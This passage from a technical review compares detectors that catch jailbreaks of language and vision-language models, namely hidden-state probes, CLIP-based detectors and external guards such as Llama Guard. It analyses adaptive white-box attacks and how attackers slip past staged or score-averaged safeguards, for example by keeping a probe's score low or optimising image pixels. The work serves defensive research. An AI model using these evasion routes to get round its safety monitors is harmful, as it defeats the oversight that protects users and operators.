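| 18, 25 and 32 | 100% | 0.995 |

Layer 18 alone detects nearly all the attacks, and adding layer 25 to the other two slightly lowers the AUROC. Reading more token positions helps a little more. With all three layers, the detection rate rises from 92.7% for the last position alone to 100% for the last five. But these attacks weren't designed to evade RTV, and extra layers might matter much more against attacks that are. Running the adaptive attack against versions of RTV with one, two and three layers would test this, but Derya and Sunar report results only for the full version.

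They also tested RTV on nine published kinds of jailbreak, with 50 prompts of each kind:

| Attack | JBShield's accuracy | RTV's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (a language model repeatedly rewrites the request) | 77% | 58% |
| AutoDAN (automatically generated, readable prompts) | 97% | 72% |
| GCG (automatically generated, meaningless text) | 98% | 88% |
| Jailbreaks collected from users | 91% | 96% |
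| Five others | 97–100% | 100% |

RTV missed 42% of PAIR's prompts. Derya and Sunar think these fluent prompts produce hidden states too close to those of harmless prompts for this kind of detector to separate. JBShield did better partly because it was calibrated with examples of each kind of attack, which a real defender may not have.

JBShield's accuracy averages 95% over the nine kinds, and RTV's averages 90%. Someone choosing between them on static results would pick JBShield, but an adaptive attacker beat it in about half of the attempts.

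### What the 7% figure measures

Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its directions, calibration data and threshold. They tried two versions of the attack on 100 prompts each and got joint success rates of 4% and 7%, compared with 53.4% for the earlier attack on JBShield. They estimated that the attacker needed 13 times as much computation.

The comparison of step counts seems to mix two kinds of average. The attack on JBShield averaged 39.6 steps, but it produced nothing for 12 of the 100 requests. Each search was limited to 600 steps. If those 12 searches ran to the limit, they alone would raise the average over all requests to at least 72, so the 39.6 figure must exclude them. Including them gives an average of about 107. The attack on RTV averaged 514.5 steps with failures included, which is about 5 times as many.

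More seriously, Derya and Sunar say that part of their attack guides the search towards inputs that look harmless to RTV, but the objective they print rewards inputs for being far from the harmless cluster. This may be an error in the write-up, in which case the 7% success rate comes from a sensible attack. But if the experiment used the printed objective, part of the attack worked against its purpose, and the low success rate is weak evidence that RTV is robust.

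A pilot on 20 prompts gives weak evidence that the experiment ran as printed. The attack worked best when this part had the lowest weight that Derya and Sunar tried, which would be expected if it were pointing the wrong way. The same result could also occur if the part was correct but drew the search away from the harmful answer. The adaptive attacks did beat the unmodified attack, which had a joint success rate of 0% against RTV, but they also searched for much longer. Derya and Sunar say that they will release their code after peer review, and the code should show whether the experiment ran as printed.

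Even if the attack was correct, 7% isn't an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve, and PAIR gives a reason to expect more. If 42% of PAIR's prompts pass RTV and more than one in six of those get a harmful answer, its joint success rate exceeds 7%. Derya and Sunar don't report how many of the prompts that pass RTV get a harmful answer.

Another reason is that the 7% applies at a threshold with a 5% false positive rate, and a public service would probably want fewer false alarms. At a 1% rate, 31 of the 164 attacks that ignored RTV would pass. Attacks of this kind routinely scored low enough to pass JBShield, and their average joint success rate against it was 46.2%. If about the same share of those 31 produced harmful answers, the joint success rate would be roughly 9% without any adaptation to RTV.

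The attack also covered only one of the two ways to pass RTV, which accepts prompts that resemble either the harmless or the harmful cluster. RTV assumes the model will refuse prompts that resemble the harmful cluster. That assumption can fail. Chua and colleagues found reworded requests that kept a strong refusal signal and still got harmful answers from a related model.

Some of the 93 unsuccessful attempts may have come close to succeeding. The seven successful attempts took 181 steps on average. If the unsuccessful ones had all run to the 600-step limit, the overall average would have been about 571 steps, but it was 514.5. Some must therefore have stopped early, perhaps because they passed RTV and drew an answer that the grader didn't count as harmful. A better attack might turn some of these into successes.

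These findings don't show that RTV is weak. It held up much better than JBShield against Derya and Sunar's attacks, and a correct attack might do no better than 7%.

### Whether the attacker's aims conflict

Derya and Sunar argue that the success rate is low because the attacker's two aims conflict. To get a harmful answer, the attacker has to push the hidden state away from the refusal direction, but they say the attacker has to align it with that direction to look harmless to RTV. This explanation matters more for this subject than the rate itself because, if it were right, it would be good news for any detector that reads the refusal signal.

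But it doesn't follow from their definition of the refusal direction, which points from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. An attacker who moves a prompt away from refusal therefore moves it towards the harmless prompts, which both weakens refusal and makes the prompt look more harmless.

Derya and Sunar report that harmless prompts align positively with the refusal direction and harmful prompts align negatively. This can't be right if the direction runs from harmless to harmful, as defined, because harmful prompts must then lie further along it on average. The simplest explanation is that the experiments used the reverse direction. Moving along that direction weakens refusal and also makes the prompt look harmless, so the two aims are again compatible. The aims conflict only if one combines the defined direction with the measured signs.

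A real conflict of a different kind is still possible. To pass RTV by looking harmless, an attacker needs a normal pattern across all 15 cosines, and weakening refusal at layer 18 doesn't guarantee a normal pattern at layer 32. The attacks on JBShield drifted back towards the harmful side in the later layers. The model may need to represent the harmful content there to write about it, or the attack's objective may not have rewarded controlling those layers. Testing an attack with a correct evasion term could help distinguish these explanations.

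In Derya and Sunar's tests, about 95% of the adaptive attempts got the model to comply, but few passed RTV, and every attempt that did pass also got the model to comply. They conclude that evasion is the hard part, which seems right for these attacks, but the results don't show that evading RTV conflicts with getting the model to comply. If evasion tended to prevent compliance, some of the 200 attempts should have passed RTV and then been refused, and none were. The search may have stopped only when it had achieved both aims, which would hide such cases, so the evidence against a conflict is also weak.

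### Why text results don't settle the question for images

The attacker in these experiments could only add text to a request. Because text is discrete, the attacker can use gradients only to guess which replacement tokens might help, and then has to test those tokens. Pixel values can be adjusted gradually using the gradient, so an attack that fails with text might succeed with an image.

Derya and Sunar leave open whether RTV would withstand attackers who can set the model's input vectors directly. Bailey and colleagues found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2026) that such attackers could defeat leading defences that read hidden states, including some based on Mahalanobis distance. Treating this as a separate threat is reasonable for a text chatbot, because users type tokens and can't supply vectors. But a vision-language model's encoder turns uploaded images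 into continuous vectors, which gives ordinary users some control over the input vectors.

RTV's small fingerprint might be a weakness, because each number that a detector checks is a condition the attacker has to meet. RTV checks only 15 cosines, which is few compared with the thousands of numbers in a hidden state or the hundreds of thousands in an image. Derya and Sunar argue that these cosines constrain the attacker in a way that raw hidden states don't, because they are tied to refusal. They accept that the fingerprint's size doesn't make it robust by itself, so the main remaining reason to expect robustness is the supposed conflict between the attacker's aims.

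An image attack could also be harder than a text attack, because the attacker can use only visual tokens that the encoder and projector produce from some image. In the text experiments, the attacker's tokens came at the end of the request, close to the positions that JBShield and RTV read, whereas the image in a typical LLaVA prompt comes before the question and can influence the last positions only through attention. Neo and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of this influence arrives in the middle layers, so an image may have less control over the hidden states in earlier layers.

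*JailBound* (2025) reports that attackers with white-box access to a vision-language model can push inputs across the model's internal boundary between inputs it treats as unsafe and those it treats as safe. Whether such inputs would also get past a separate detector depends on what that detector reads, as the difference between JBShield and RTV shows.

Successful text attacks carry over to vision-language models more easily than failed ones, because these models also accept text. An attacker who can beat a detector with text alone can still do so when images are allowed, provided the model and detector stay the same. Llama-3-8B with JBShield and LLaVA with HiddenDetect differ in both. JBShield requires two separate scores to be high, while HiddenDetect adds up a signal from 14 layers.

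RTV would also need a new baseline for normal inputs before anyone could use it with images. Azov and colleagues plotted the hidden states of three vision-language models and found that inputs with images fell in a different region from text-only inputs, so a version of RTV calibrated on text might flag ordinary photographs as outliers. Calibrating it on images would solve that, but the harmless cluster would have to be wide enough to include requests with anything from holiday photos to medical scans. A wider cluster causes fewer false alarms but also makes it easier for an attacker to craft an input that falls inside it.

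## External guards facing the same attacker

An external guard doesn't use the protected model's hidden states, so an image that suppresses the refusal signal in them may have no effect on the guard. But if the guard accepts images, an attacker who knows its encoder and weights can adjust the pixels to fool it too. The protection a guard adds depends mostly on whether the attacker can see its weights and whether the guard judges the request or the answer.

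### What a guard reads and returns

*ProGuard* (2025), which introduces one such guard, defines the task compactly. The guard *G* takes the request *Q*, a list of harms *T* and, if the protected model has already replied, the answer *R*:

(verdict on *Q*, verdict on *R*, category of harm) = *G*(*Q*, *R*, *T*)

Without an answer, the guard returns only the verdict on the request and the category.

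*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard that Meta built by fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model. Its input has four parts: numbered descriptions of 13 hazards, an instruction to judge either the request or the answer, the conversation with its image, and the format for the verdict. The hazards range from violent crime to false information about elections. The guard writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the hazards involved. During training, Meta randomly left out hazards that an example didn't involve, so that the guard would learn to apply only the hazards it was given.

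The verdict is a choice between output tokens, so its probability has a gradient for every pixel, just as a hidden-state detector's score does.

On Meta's internal test set, the guard was much better at judging answers than requests:

| Task | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judging requests | 62.3% | 5.2% |
| Judging answers | 91.6% | 1.6% |

Chi and colleagues think requests are harder to classify than answers because requests are often ambiguous. If a user sends a picture of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", the verdict depends on which object the user means, which is usually clear from the answer.

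A guard takes much longer to run than a hidden-state detector. In *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) measured 2.3 seconds per request for Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter successor. Hua and colleagues found that their detectors added at most 0.036 seconds to LLaVA's 0.64-second pass over the input. The two groups used different hardware, but that can't explain most of a gap this large.

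Some newer guards reason in writing before they give a verdict. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) describes a guard trained with a reward that accounts for the length of its reasoning, because every extra token takes more compute. *OmniGuard* (2025) extends the approach to video and audio. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) introduces a guard that checks the protected model's reasoning for harmful content, and reports an average F1 score of 93.1% on its own benchmark, compared with 88.9% for GPT-5.

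The written reasoning doesn't reliably record what the guard saw. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) tested eight methods of producing such explanations, with five vision-language models and four datasets, and found that the explanations often contained hallucinations. An operator therefore can't use the explanation to check whether an altered image misled the guard. A false explanation doesn't always mean a missed attack, though, because a guard can reach the right verdict for a wrong reason.

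### A detector built on CLIP

JailDAM lies between a full guard and a hidden-state detector. It is small and fast like a hidden-state detector, but it uses CLIP's embeddings and needs no access to the protected model. Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, start from a written policy. They had GPT-4o turn each category of harm into 40 short concepts, such as "data breaches" for privacy, and encoded the concepts with CLIP. For a new request, JailDAM compares the CLIP vector *E* of the text, and separately that of the image, with the matrix *P* of stored concepts:

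*Z* = softmax(*E Pᵀ* / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the vectors, and *Z* shows how the input's similarity is spread over the harmful concepts. JailDAM joins the *Z* vectors for text and image, and, as in Learning to Detect, an autoencoder trained only on harmless inputs tries to rebuild them. JailDAM flags the request if the error is large.

JailDAM also changes while in use. When an input matches a stored concept strongly enough, the part of the input that the existing concepts don't explain replaces the least-used concept. This updating raised the AUROC on FigStep from 0.838 to 0.945. But earlier inputs then affect later scores, so an attacker who sends many requests could have some influence over the detector. Nian and colleagues tested JailDAM on existing attack collections, which can't show whether this is a real problem.

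The autoencoder's errors explain JailDAM's false alarms on medical scans. Hua and colleagues measured an average error of 0.166 for the scans, 0.158 for attacks and 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, so the scans looked slightly more suspicious than the attacks.

Nian and colleagues designed JailDAM for attacks that hide a request in the visible structure of an image, such as drawn text, and suggest other defences for altered pixels. This matters because JailDAM relies on CLIP, and Malik (2026) found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that the original CLIP is severely vulnerable to changes of up to eight brightness steps per pixel value. An attacker who knows JailDAM's stored concepts and autoencoder could follow gradients through both and through CLIP. But the pixels affect only the image half of *Z*, so an openly harmful question would still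 contribute its own error.

Malik also found that encoders trained on adversarial images made vision-language models much harder to jailbreak. Such an encoder might make JailDAM more robust too, although JailDAM would probably need a new autoencoder and threshold.

### Static comparisons

Three published comparisons on shared data favour the hidden-state detectors. These are the AUROCs, with LLaVA as the protected model for the hidden-state detectors:

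| Test run by | External safeguard | AUROC | Hidden-state detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4V as a judge | 0.752 | HiddenDetect | 0.922 |
| Nian and colleagues | LlavaGuard | 0.755 | HiddenDetect | 0.805 |
| Hua and colleagues | JailDAM | 0.789 | MCD | 0.986 |

HiddenDetect's designers ran the first comparison, and GPT-4V is a general model not trained as a guard. GPT-4V's average fell from 0.752 with LLaVA to 0.727 with CogVLM and 0.674 with Qwen-VL, which is odd because a judge that sees only the request should do equally well whichever model it protects. Perhaps GPT-4V judged the models' answers instead. It would then have rated refusals as safe, and the test would have counted those correct verdicts as missed attacks.

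The comparison with LlavaGuard is more neutral, because Nian and colleagues were promoting neither detector. LlavaGuard is a vision-language model trained on images that experts had labelled with a safety rating, a category and a reason. Its purpose is to clean datasets and moderate images, so recognising a jailbreak made of an image and a question is not quite the task it was built for. It still did better than HiddenDetect on two of the three attack sets:

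| Attack set | LlavaGuard | HiddenDetect |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.743 | 0.827 |
| FigStep | 0.836 | 0.577 |
| JailBreakV | 0.843 | 0.833 |

HiddenDetect's overall lead therefore comes from MM-SafetyBench alone. Which version was used affected the results more than which of the two methods was used. A larger LlavaGuard, built on a different language model, had an overall AUROC of 0.380, while HiddenDetect's AUROC rose to 0.84 on the larger LLaVA.

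Hua and colleagues report the same LlavaGuard and HiddenDetect results, as 75.5% and 80.5%. Every digit matches, so they evidently copied the numbers instead of rerunning the detectors. They evidently also copied HiddenDetect's low scores on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, so those scores are not independent retests. Nian and colleagues name MM-Vet as their harmless set, as Jiang and colleagues do, so different harmless inputs are a less likely explanation for the low scores than they first appear.

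Hua and colleagues compared JailDAM with their own MCD, but only MCD had learned from malicious examples. When JailDAM is also given such examples, its AUROC is 0.915, which closes nearly two-thirds of the gap with MCD and is higher than HiddenDetect's on all three models in the test. An external detector with good training data can therefore outperform a hidden-state detector that has none.

Easy tests can also understate the value of internal access. In Hua and colleagues' simpler test, the crude distance measure that did so well with LLaVA's hidden states did almost as well with embeddings from FLAVA, a separate model, reaching an AUROC of 0.977. On the mixed test, the better of two simple classifiers using FLAVA's embeddings reached only 0.617.

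### The closest head-to-head test

Yeon and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 and a simple hidden-state detector against the same attacks on LLaVA-1.5. They also tested their own method, FlowGuard, which uses the protected model's output probabilities instead of its hidden states.

FlowGuard runs the protected model three times: with the question alone, with the image and a neutral prompt, and with both. Each run gives a probability distribution *P* for the first output token, and FlowGuard computes four numbers from the three distributions:

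*U*(image) = KL(*P*(both) ‖ *P*(question))

*U*(question) = KL(*P*(both) ‖ *P*(image))

*R* = 1 − JSD(*P*(question) ‖ *P*(image))

*S* = ½[*H*(*P*(question)) + *H*(*P*(image))] − *H*(*P*(both))

KL measures how poorly the second distribution predicts the first, JSD measures the difference between them symmetrically on a scale from 0 to 1, and entropy, *H*, measures uncertainty. Combining a harmless image and question usually makes the model more certain, so *S* is positive. An anomaly detector trained on harmless inputs flags unusual combinations of the four numbers.

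The table shows how many requests from MM-SafetyBench got a harmful answer with each defence in place. Since a flagged request counts as a failure for the attacker, these are joint success rates for static attacks:

| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 4 | Hidden-state baseline | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 38.2% | 6.2% | 24.5% | 3.2% |
| FigStep | 84.0% | 4.1% | 39.4% | 7.2% |
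| VAJM (gradient-optimised image) | 51.0% | 11.5% | 32.5% | 6.1% |
| APGD (gradient-optimised image) | 56.2% | 9.8% | 35.2% | 6.4% |
| UMK (optimised image and text) | 96.0% | 11.5% | 52.8% | 8.7% |

Llama Guard 4 stopped far more attacks than the hidden-state baseline, with fewer false alarms. Yeon and colleagues didn't set the defences to the same false positive rate, but their accuracy results allow an estimate of each rate. If a blocked question counts as a wrong answer and blocked questions are otherwise typical, Llama Guard 4 blocked about 0.6% of ordinary image questions and the baseline about 14%. On harmless questions about sensitive subjects, the estimates are 9% and 29%. FlowGuard blocked about 3% of each kind.

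But the baseline is a poor example of a hidden-state detector. It is trained without malicious examples and reads the uncompressed final layer, where HiddenDetect found attacks hard to separate. Yeon and colleagues included it to show that FlowGuard's four numbers help. Their result doesn't show how Llama Guard 4 would compare with MCD or JDJN.

Llama Guard 4 was weaker on requests from VLSU, where the harm can come from the combination of image and text. On these requests, UMK's success rate was 28.4% with Llama Guard 4 and 8.4% with FlowGuard. FigStep's success rate with Llama Guard 4 was 22.7% on VLSU and 4.1% on MM-SafetyBench. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which promotes a rival guard, reports no score above 49 out of 100 for Llama Guard 4 on benchmarks of image prompts, and one as low as 3.9. A single detection rate is therefore a poor summary of this guard's performance too.

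In the main experiments, FlowGuard was the only guard tested against an attack designed to evade it. Yeon and colleagues had white-box access but found no version of the attack that both succeeded often and received a normal FlowGuard score. FlowGuard's AUROC stayed at 0.78 or above until the attack stopped producing harmful answers. This is encouraging, but an AUROC of 0.78 is compatible with FlowGuard catching no attacks at its reported false positive rate of 2.4%.

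### When the attacker knows the guard's weights

The clearest adaptive tests of an external guard are Meta's own, from 2024. Chi and colleagues gave the attacker white-box access to Llama Guard 3 Vision and measured how many harmful items it passed as safe. They used 100 conversations with images for the image attacks and another 100 without images for the text attacks:

| What the attacker changed | What the guard judged | Passed before | Passed after |
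|---|---|---|---|
| Image, slightly | Request | 21% | 70% |
| Image, without limit | Request | 21% | 82% |
| Image, slightly | Answer | 6% | 22% |
| Image, without limit | Answer | 6% | 27% |
| Text of the request | Request | 4% | 72% |
| Text of the request | Answer | 16% | 30% |
| Text of the answer | Answer | 16% | 75% |

A small change to the image got most harmful requests past the guard. The guard was much more robust when it judged the answer, even though it still received the altered image. Chi and colleagues conclude that in this case it relies mainly on the answer and largely ignores manipulation of the request.

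With 100 conversations, chance could easily explain the difference between 22% and 27%, but not the one between 70% and 22%. A more lenient threshold doesn't explain the larger difference either, because on the internal test set the guard flagged fewer harmless items when judging answers than when judging requests.

The last row is a worst case. An attacker can change the answer's text only by making the protected model write something that misleads the guard. Chi and colleagues let the attacker see the harmful answer while optimising that text, whereas a service would normally hide a blocked answer. An attacker who can run the same open-weight model privately could see the answer anyway.

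The tests took a harmful answer as given and measured only whether the guard would pass it. They didn't require the altered image to also get a harmful answer from a protected model, so none of these numbers is a joint success rate. If the harm was in the image, an unlimited change may even remove it. The joint success rate of these attacks could be much lower than the rates in the table.

The numbers could also be too low, because a better search with the same knowledge might get more requests past the guard. Chi and colleagues call them a reasonable upper bound for practical situations because a real attacker would usually know less, but this accounts only for the attacker's knowledge.

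No later study appears to have repeated these tests on Llama Guard 4 or on a guard that reasons before judging. Reasoning might make a guard harder to attack, since the image would affect the verdict partly through text that the guard writes first. But it might also give an altered image more chances to mislead the guard, and the hallucinated explanations are a reason not to assume that reasoning helps.

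*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) later studied altered inputs that make Llama Guard 3 Vision and three other guards flag harmless conversations, which Chi and colleagues had thought was not a useful goal for an attacker. An attacker could use these false alarms to disrupt a service, and an operator who raises the threshold in response would let more real attacks through.

### One network or two

For an attacker with white-box access to both networks, an image that works against two networks may be no harder to find than one that works against a single network. The difficulty depends on how strongly jailbreaking the model conflicts with evading detection. A hidden-state detector is more likely than an external guard to create this conflict because it reads the computation that produces the answer.

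A guard that judges requests might be easier to satisfy than a detector such as JDJN, as long as the attacker knows the guard's weights. By the earlier estimate, the attacker keeps √(1 − *c*²) of their leverage, where *c* measures how far the two aims conflict. Two random directions in the space of a 336-by-336 colour image have a typical similarity of about 0.002, which would leave nearly all the leverage. The gradients of a guard and a protected model are not random relative to each other, because real networks respond to many of the same features, but even a similarity of 0.3 would leave 95%.

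Secrecy protects trained detectors more than it protects HiddenDetect. If a company secretly uses HiddenDetect on a public open-weight model, an attacker who guesses the method can run the same model, use the published token list and select similar layers. The only important unknown is then the threshold. Trained detectors are harder to copy because they depend on private examples and, for MCD and KCD, on the random starting point. But the attacker still has the exact hidden states these detectors use and can train substitutes on public data.

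A private guard gives the attacker much less information. The attacker has to learn from blocked requests or make an image against other guards and hope that it also works on the private one. A company that uses the public weights of Llama Guard 3 Vision gets little of this benefit. Fine-tuning a private copy might help, but the copy could stay similar enough for attacks on the public version to work on it too.

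Transfer is a realistic risk. Yang, Wang and colleagues report in *Multi-Faceted Attack* that attacks often got past stacked defences and that images made for one vision encoder also worked on other models. Shared encoders are a likely reason, which is particularly relevant to JailDAM because it and LLaVA both use CLIP. If they use the same version, the detector and the protected model receive the same distorted representation of an altered image.

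An adversarial image that transfers to other models may not transfer to a guard. It may get harmful answers from several models because it pushes their shared encoders in the same direction, but to get past a guard, it must also move the verdict towards "safe". An image that introduces a harmful concept through the protected model's encoder might do the same in the guard, making the guard more likely to flag it. An attacker facing a private guard needs one image that both draws out a harmful answer and gets a "safe" verdict, but can test only whether it draws out the answer.

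### Judging the answer

An image can weaken the refusal signal without making the answer any less harmful, so a guard that judges the answer still receives the harmful text.

An image can influence a text-only guard only through what the protected model writes. Chi and colleagues recommend adding text-only checks for this reason, and suggest limiting the use of images where safety is critical. They also recommend judging both the request and the answer. An attacker then needs one image that passes both checks, and the image attack on the answer check alone succeeded at most 27% of the time.

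A text-only guard misses harm that depends on the picture. A name is harmless in most answers, but Llama Guard 3 Vision treats it as a possible privacy violation if the user has asked who the person in a photograph is. Similarly, a guard can't interpret "choose the second bottle from the left" without the image. Giving the guard the image supplies this context but also lets the attacker use the image, their most flexible input, against the guard.

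The attacker may also be able to get the harmful text in a form that is still useful but that the guard doesn't recognise. The guard can fail badly when the answer itself contains text designed to mislead it, as the 75% in the last row of Meta's results shows. But getting a protected model to reliably produce such text along with the harmful answer is much harder than changing pixels.

A guard that checks the answer also forces the service to either delay the answer until the check is finished or show unchecked text. Hua and colleagues mention monitors that check an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway, which reduces the delay but may let the first harmful sentences through. A hidden-state detector avoids both problems by blocking the request before the model generates its first token. It can also respond to the protected model's own representation of the image, which may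 differ from that of a guard with a different encoder.

### No equal test of both

No published study appears to have run the same adaptive image attack against a hidden-state detector and an external guard at equal false positive rates. The nearest available results come from separate experiments:

| Safeguard | Attacks that passed | Did the image also have to produce the harmful answer? | False positive rate |
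|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, judging requests | 70–82% | No | 5.2% on a separate test set |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, judging answers | 22–27% | No | 1.6% on a separate test set |
| JDJN | 9.7% | Yes | Not given for this test |

These results don't show that JDJN is the most robust of the three. Gan and colleagues' attack had to get a harmful answer as well as evade JDJN, while Meta's attack could use every pixel to mislead the guard. If Meta's attack had also needed to get a harmful answer, fewer images would probably have succeeded.

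## Combining and retraining detectors

A defender can combine a hidden-state detector with an external guard, as the AI company Anthropic does in a system for Claude, its family of language models. Defenders can also update a detector with new attacks, train it against attackers, or hide and randomise parts of it. All of these could make attacks harder, but few tests have let the attacker adapt to the change.

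### A probe in front of a guard

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's hidden states. At each token position *t*, it joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector *v*(*t*) and computes

*z*(*t*) = *w* · *v*(*t*) + *b*

where training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*. A running average smooths the scores, so that one odd token can't set off the probe. Unlike HiddenDetect and the four learned detectors, the probe keeps reading while Claude writes its answer, so it can use the signals of harm that Chua and colleagues found at that stage.

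If the probe's score passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to an external guard, which reads the request together with the answer so far. The final score combines the two:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(guard)

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the guard, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Since nearly all of this traffic was presumably harmless, the false positive rate is close to 0.05%, or about 500 wrongly blocked requests per million harmless ones.

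The probe adds almost no compute, because the model already produces the hidden states. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds roughly 1% extra compute, compared with 23.7% for the original version.

To test robustness, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious jailbreak was one that got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The results for four successive systems were:

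| System | Compute cost relative to the first | Traffic refused | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One guard that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small guard, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and guard | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. They could adapt after every blocked attempt, but they had only API access, so they couldn't use the probe's gradients.

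The evidence that the probe saves money is much stronger than the evidence that it improves robustness. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, so the chance of finding at most one would be about 50%. Even at the first system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. Experts outside the reward programme also found jailbreaks for the third system that worked on all the questions, while the programme's participants had found none. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attack later evaded Anthropic's deployed classifier in 92% to 100% of cases, though that test may not have included the probe.

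Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because manipulating a model's internal representations is harder than manipulating its output. The red-teaming is consistent with this argument but doesn't test it directly. An attacker who knew JBShield's rule manipulated both the internal representations and the output in about half of the attempts.

Cunningham and colleagues don't mention images. Their probe could in principle use the hidden states of visual tokens, but it would need suitable training data and new thresholds. How it combines token positions would also matter, since an image can add hundreds of them. When Hua and colleagues averaged LLaVA's hidden states over all positions instead of using only the last, the AUROC of their KCD detector fell from 0.977 to 0.727.

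Google DeepMind has tested a similar arrangement for Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The system allows requests that score below a lower threshold, blocks those that score above an upper one, and has a language model classify the rest. Consulting the language model for 8% of requests gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. But Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

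### What the attacker has to pass

When two detectors run in stages, an attack doesn't have to get past both. In Anthropic's system, the guard checks only the exchanges that the probe sends to it, so an attacker who keeps the probe's score low enough avoids the guard entirely. Anthropic partly makes up for this by setting the probe's threshold low. The probe sends on about 110 times as much traffic as the system refuses, so it is much harder to get past than a probe that made the final decision at the same refusal rate.

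Averaging the scores can also let through an exchange that the guard alone would have blocked. Suppose the system blocks an exchange if the final score is above 0, and the probe gives −1.5, which is just high enough to involve the guard. If the guard gives +1.5, the final score is 0.55 × (−1.5) + 0.45 × 1.5 = −0.15, so the exchange passes. Blocking whenever either score is too high would avoid this, but it would raise more false alarms. Two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless requests could together flag up to 2%.

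Even when an attack must pass both detectors, multiplying their miss rates doesn't give the joint rate. Suppose a probe misses 20 of 100 attack images and a guard misses 30. Multiplication suggests that 6 will pass both, but the number depends on how the misses overlap:

| Overlap | Images that pass both |
|---|---|
| The guard catches every image the probe misses | 0 |
| The misses are unrelated | 6 |
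| The guard misses every image the probe misses | 20 |

Cunningham and colleagues found that, on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, their probe's scores correlated less with a guard's scores than two guards' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a guard stopped more attacks than combining the two guards. These results are a good reason to combine different kinds of detector, although they chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it.

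But a low correlation on old attacks doesn't limit an adaptive attacker, who looks for inputs on which both detectors fail. Even if such inputs are rare, the attacker can find one by trying many images. If 2% of the images pass both detectors and get a harmful answer, and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success.

### Adding examples of a new attack

Hua and colleagues tested how quickly their detectors learn a new kind of attack. They used the multi-turn attacks that MCD and KCD had failed to detect without training examples, with a reported accuracy of 11.2%. After 5 to 10 examples, detection improved greatly, and the detectors still did well on the original test data.

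They explain this with a bound on the number of examples needed for each kind of attack:

*n* ≥ *C* × (*r* + 1) / *ε*² × log(2*K* / *δ*)

Here *r* is the number of dimensions in which attacks of that kind vary, *ε* is the acceptable error in the detector's score, *K* is the number of kinds of attack, *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure, and *C* is an unknown constant. Few examples are enough if the attacks vary in only a few dimensions. For one kind of attack with *r* = 2, *ε* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is about 44*C*. Hua and colleagues infer that *C* is between 0.1 and 0.3 because 5 to 15 examples were enough in practice. The formula is therefore a plausible explanation for the fast learning, but not a prediction of how many examples were needed, since *C* was estimated from that result.

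The bound also does little against an attacker who changes the attack again. It covers only inputs within a Mahalanobis distance of 1 from the centre of the attacks it describes. If those attacks follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, as in the example, only about 39% of them are that close, and an adaptive attacker would aim outside that region.

The value of fast updating depends on how hard it is for the attacker to respond. If the attacker has to invent a new kind of attack each time, a defender who needs only ten examples has a good chance of keeping up. But if the attacker has white-box access and can run the same image search against the updated detector, the update may only add some computing time to the attack. Hua and colleagues didn't test attacks adapted to the updated detector. When Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples, their attack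 kept working, but those examples didn't come from that attack.

The defender also has to find the first few examples, which are attacks the detector missed. They could come from user reports or from a guard that checks answers. The attack keeps working until someone finds them, so the delay could matter more than whether the detector needs five examples or fifty.

### Training against the attacker

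In adversarial training, the defender repeatedly attacks the current detector, adds the successful attacks to the training data and retrains the detector. The defender can also retrain the protected model so that attacks leave a clearer signal. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) tested a learned monitor and model retraining on small text models.

The monitors resemble HiddenDetect. Instead of the logit lens, they use

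lens(*h*) = *U J*(*l*) *h*

where *J*(*l*) is a matrix that estimates how a change in the hidden state at layer *l* would change the final one. The simplest monitor reads the last token position of the prompt, takes the 100 highest-ranked tokens at each layer, and counts those on a list of safety words, with more weight for higher ranks. Mosafer set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts.

Attackers with white-box access who could add text to the prompt beat this monitor easily. On a model with half a billion parameters, 84% of the attacks that didn't take the monitor into account got the model to start complying, and none triggered the monitor. Of the attacks designed to avoid triggering it, 78% succeeded, again without detection. These rates overstate the danger, because a model can start complying without giving a harmful answer. One automatic grader rated at most 13% of any model's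 answers as harmful, while another rated up to 47% as harmful.

Mosafer then tried stronger monitors. One was a classifier trained on the word counts from every layer, and it was the only monitor that Mosafer concluded had resisted an attack designed against it:

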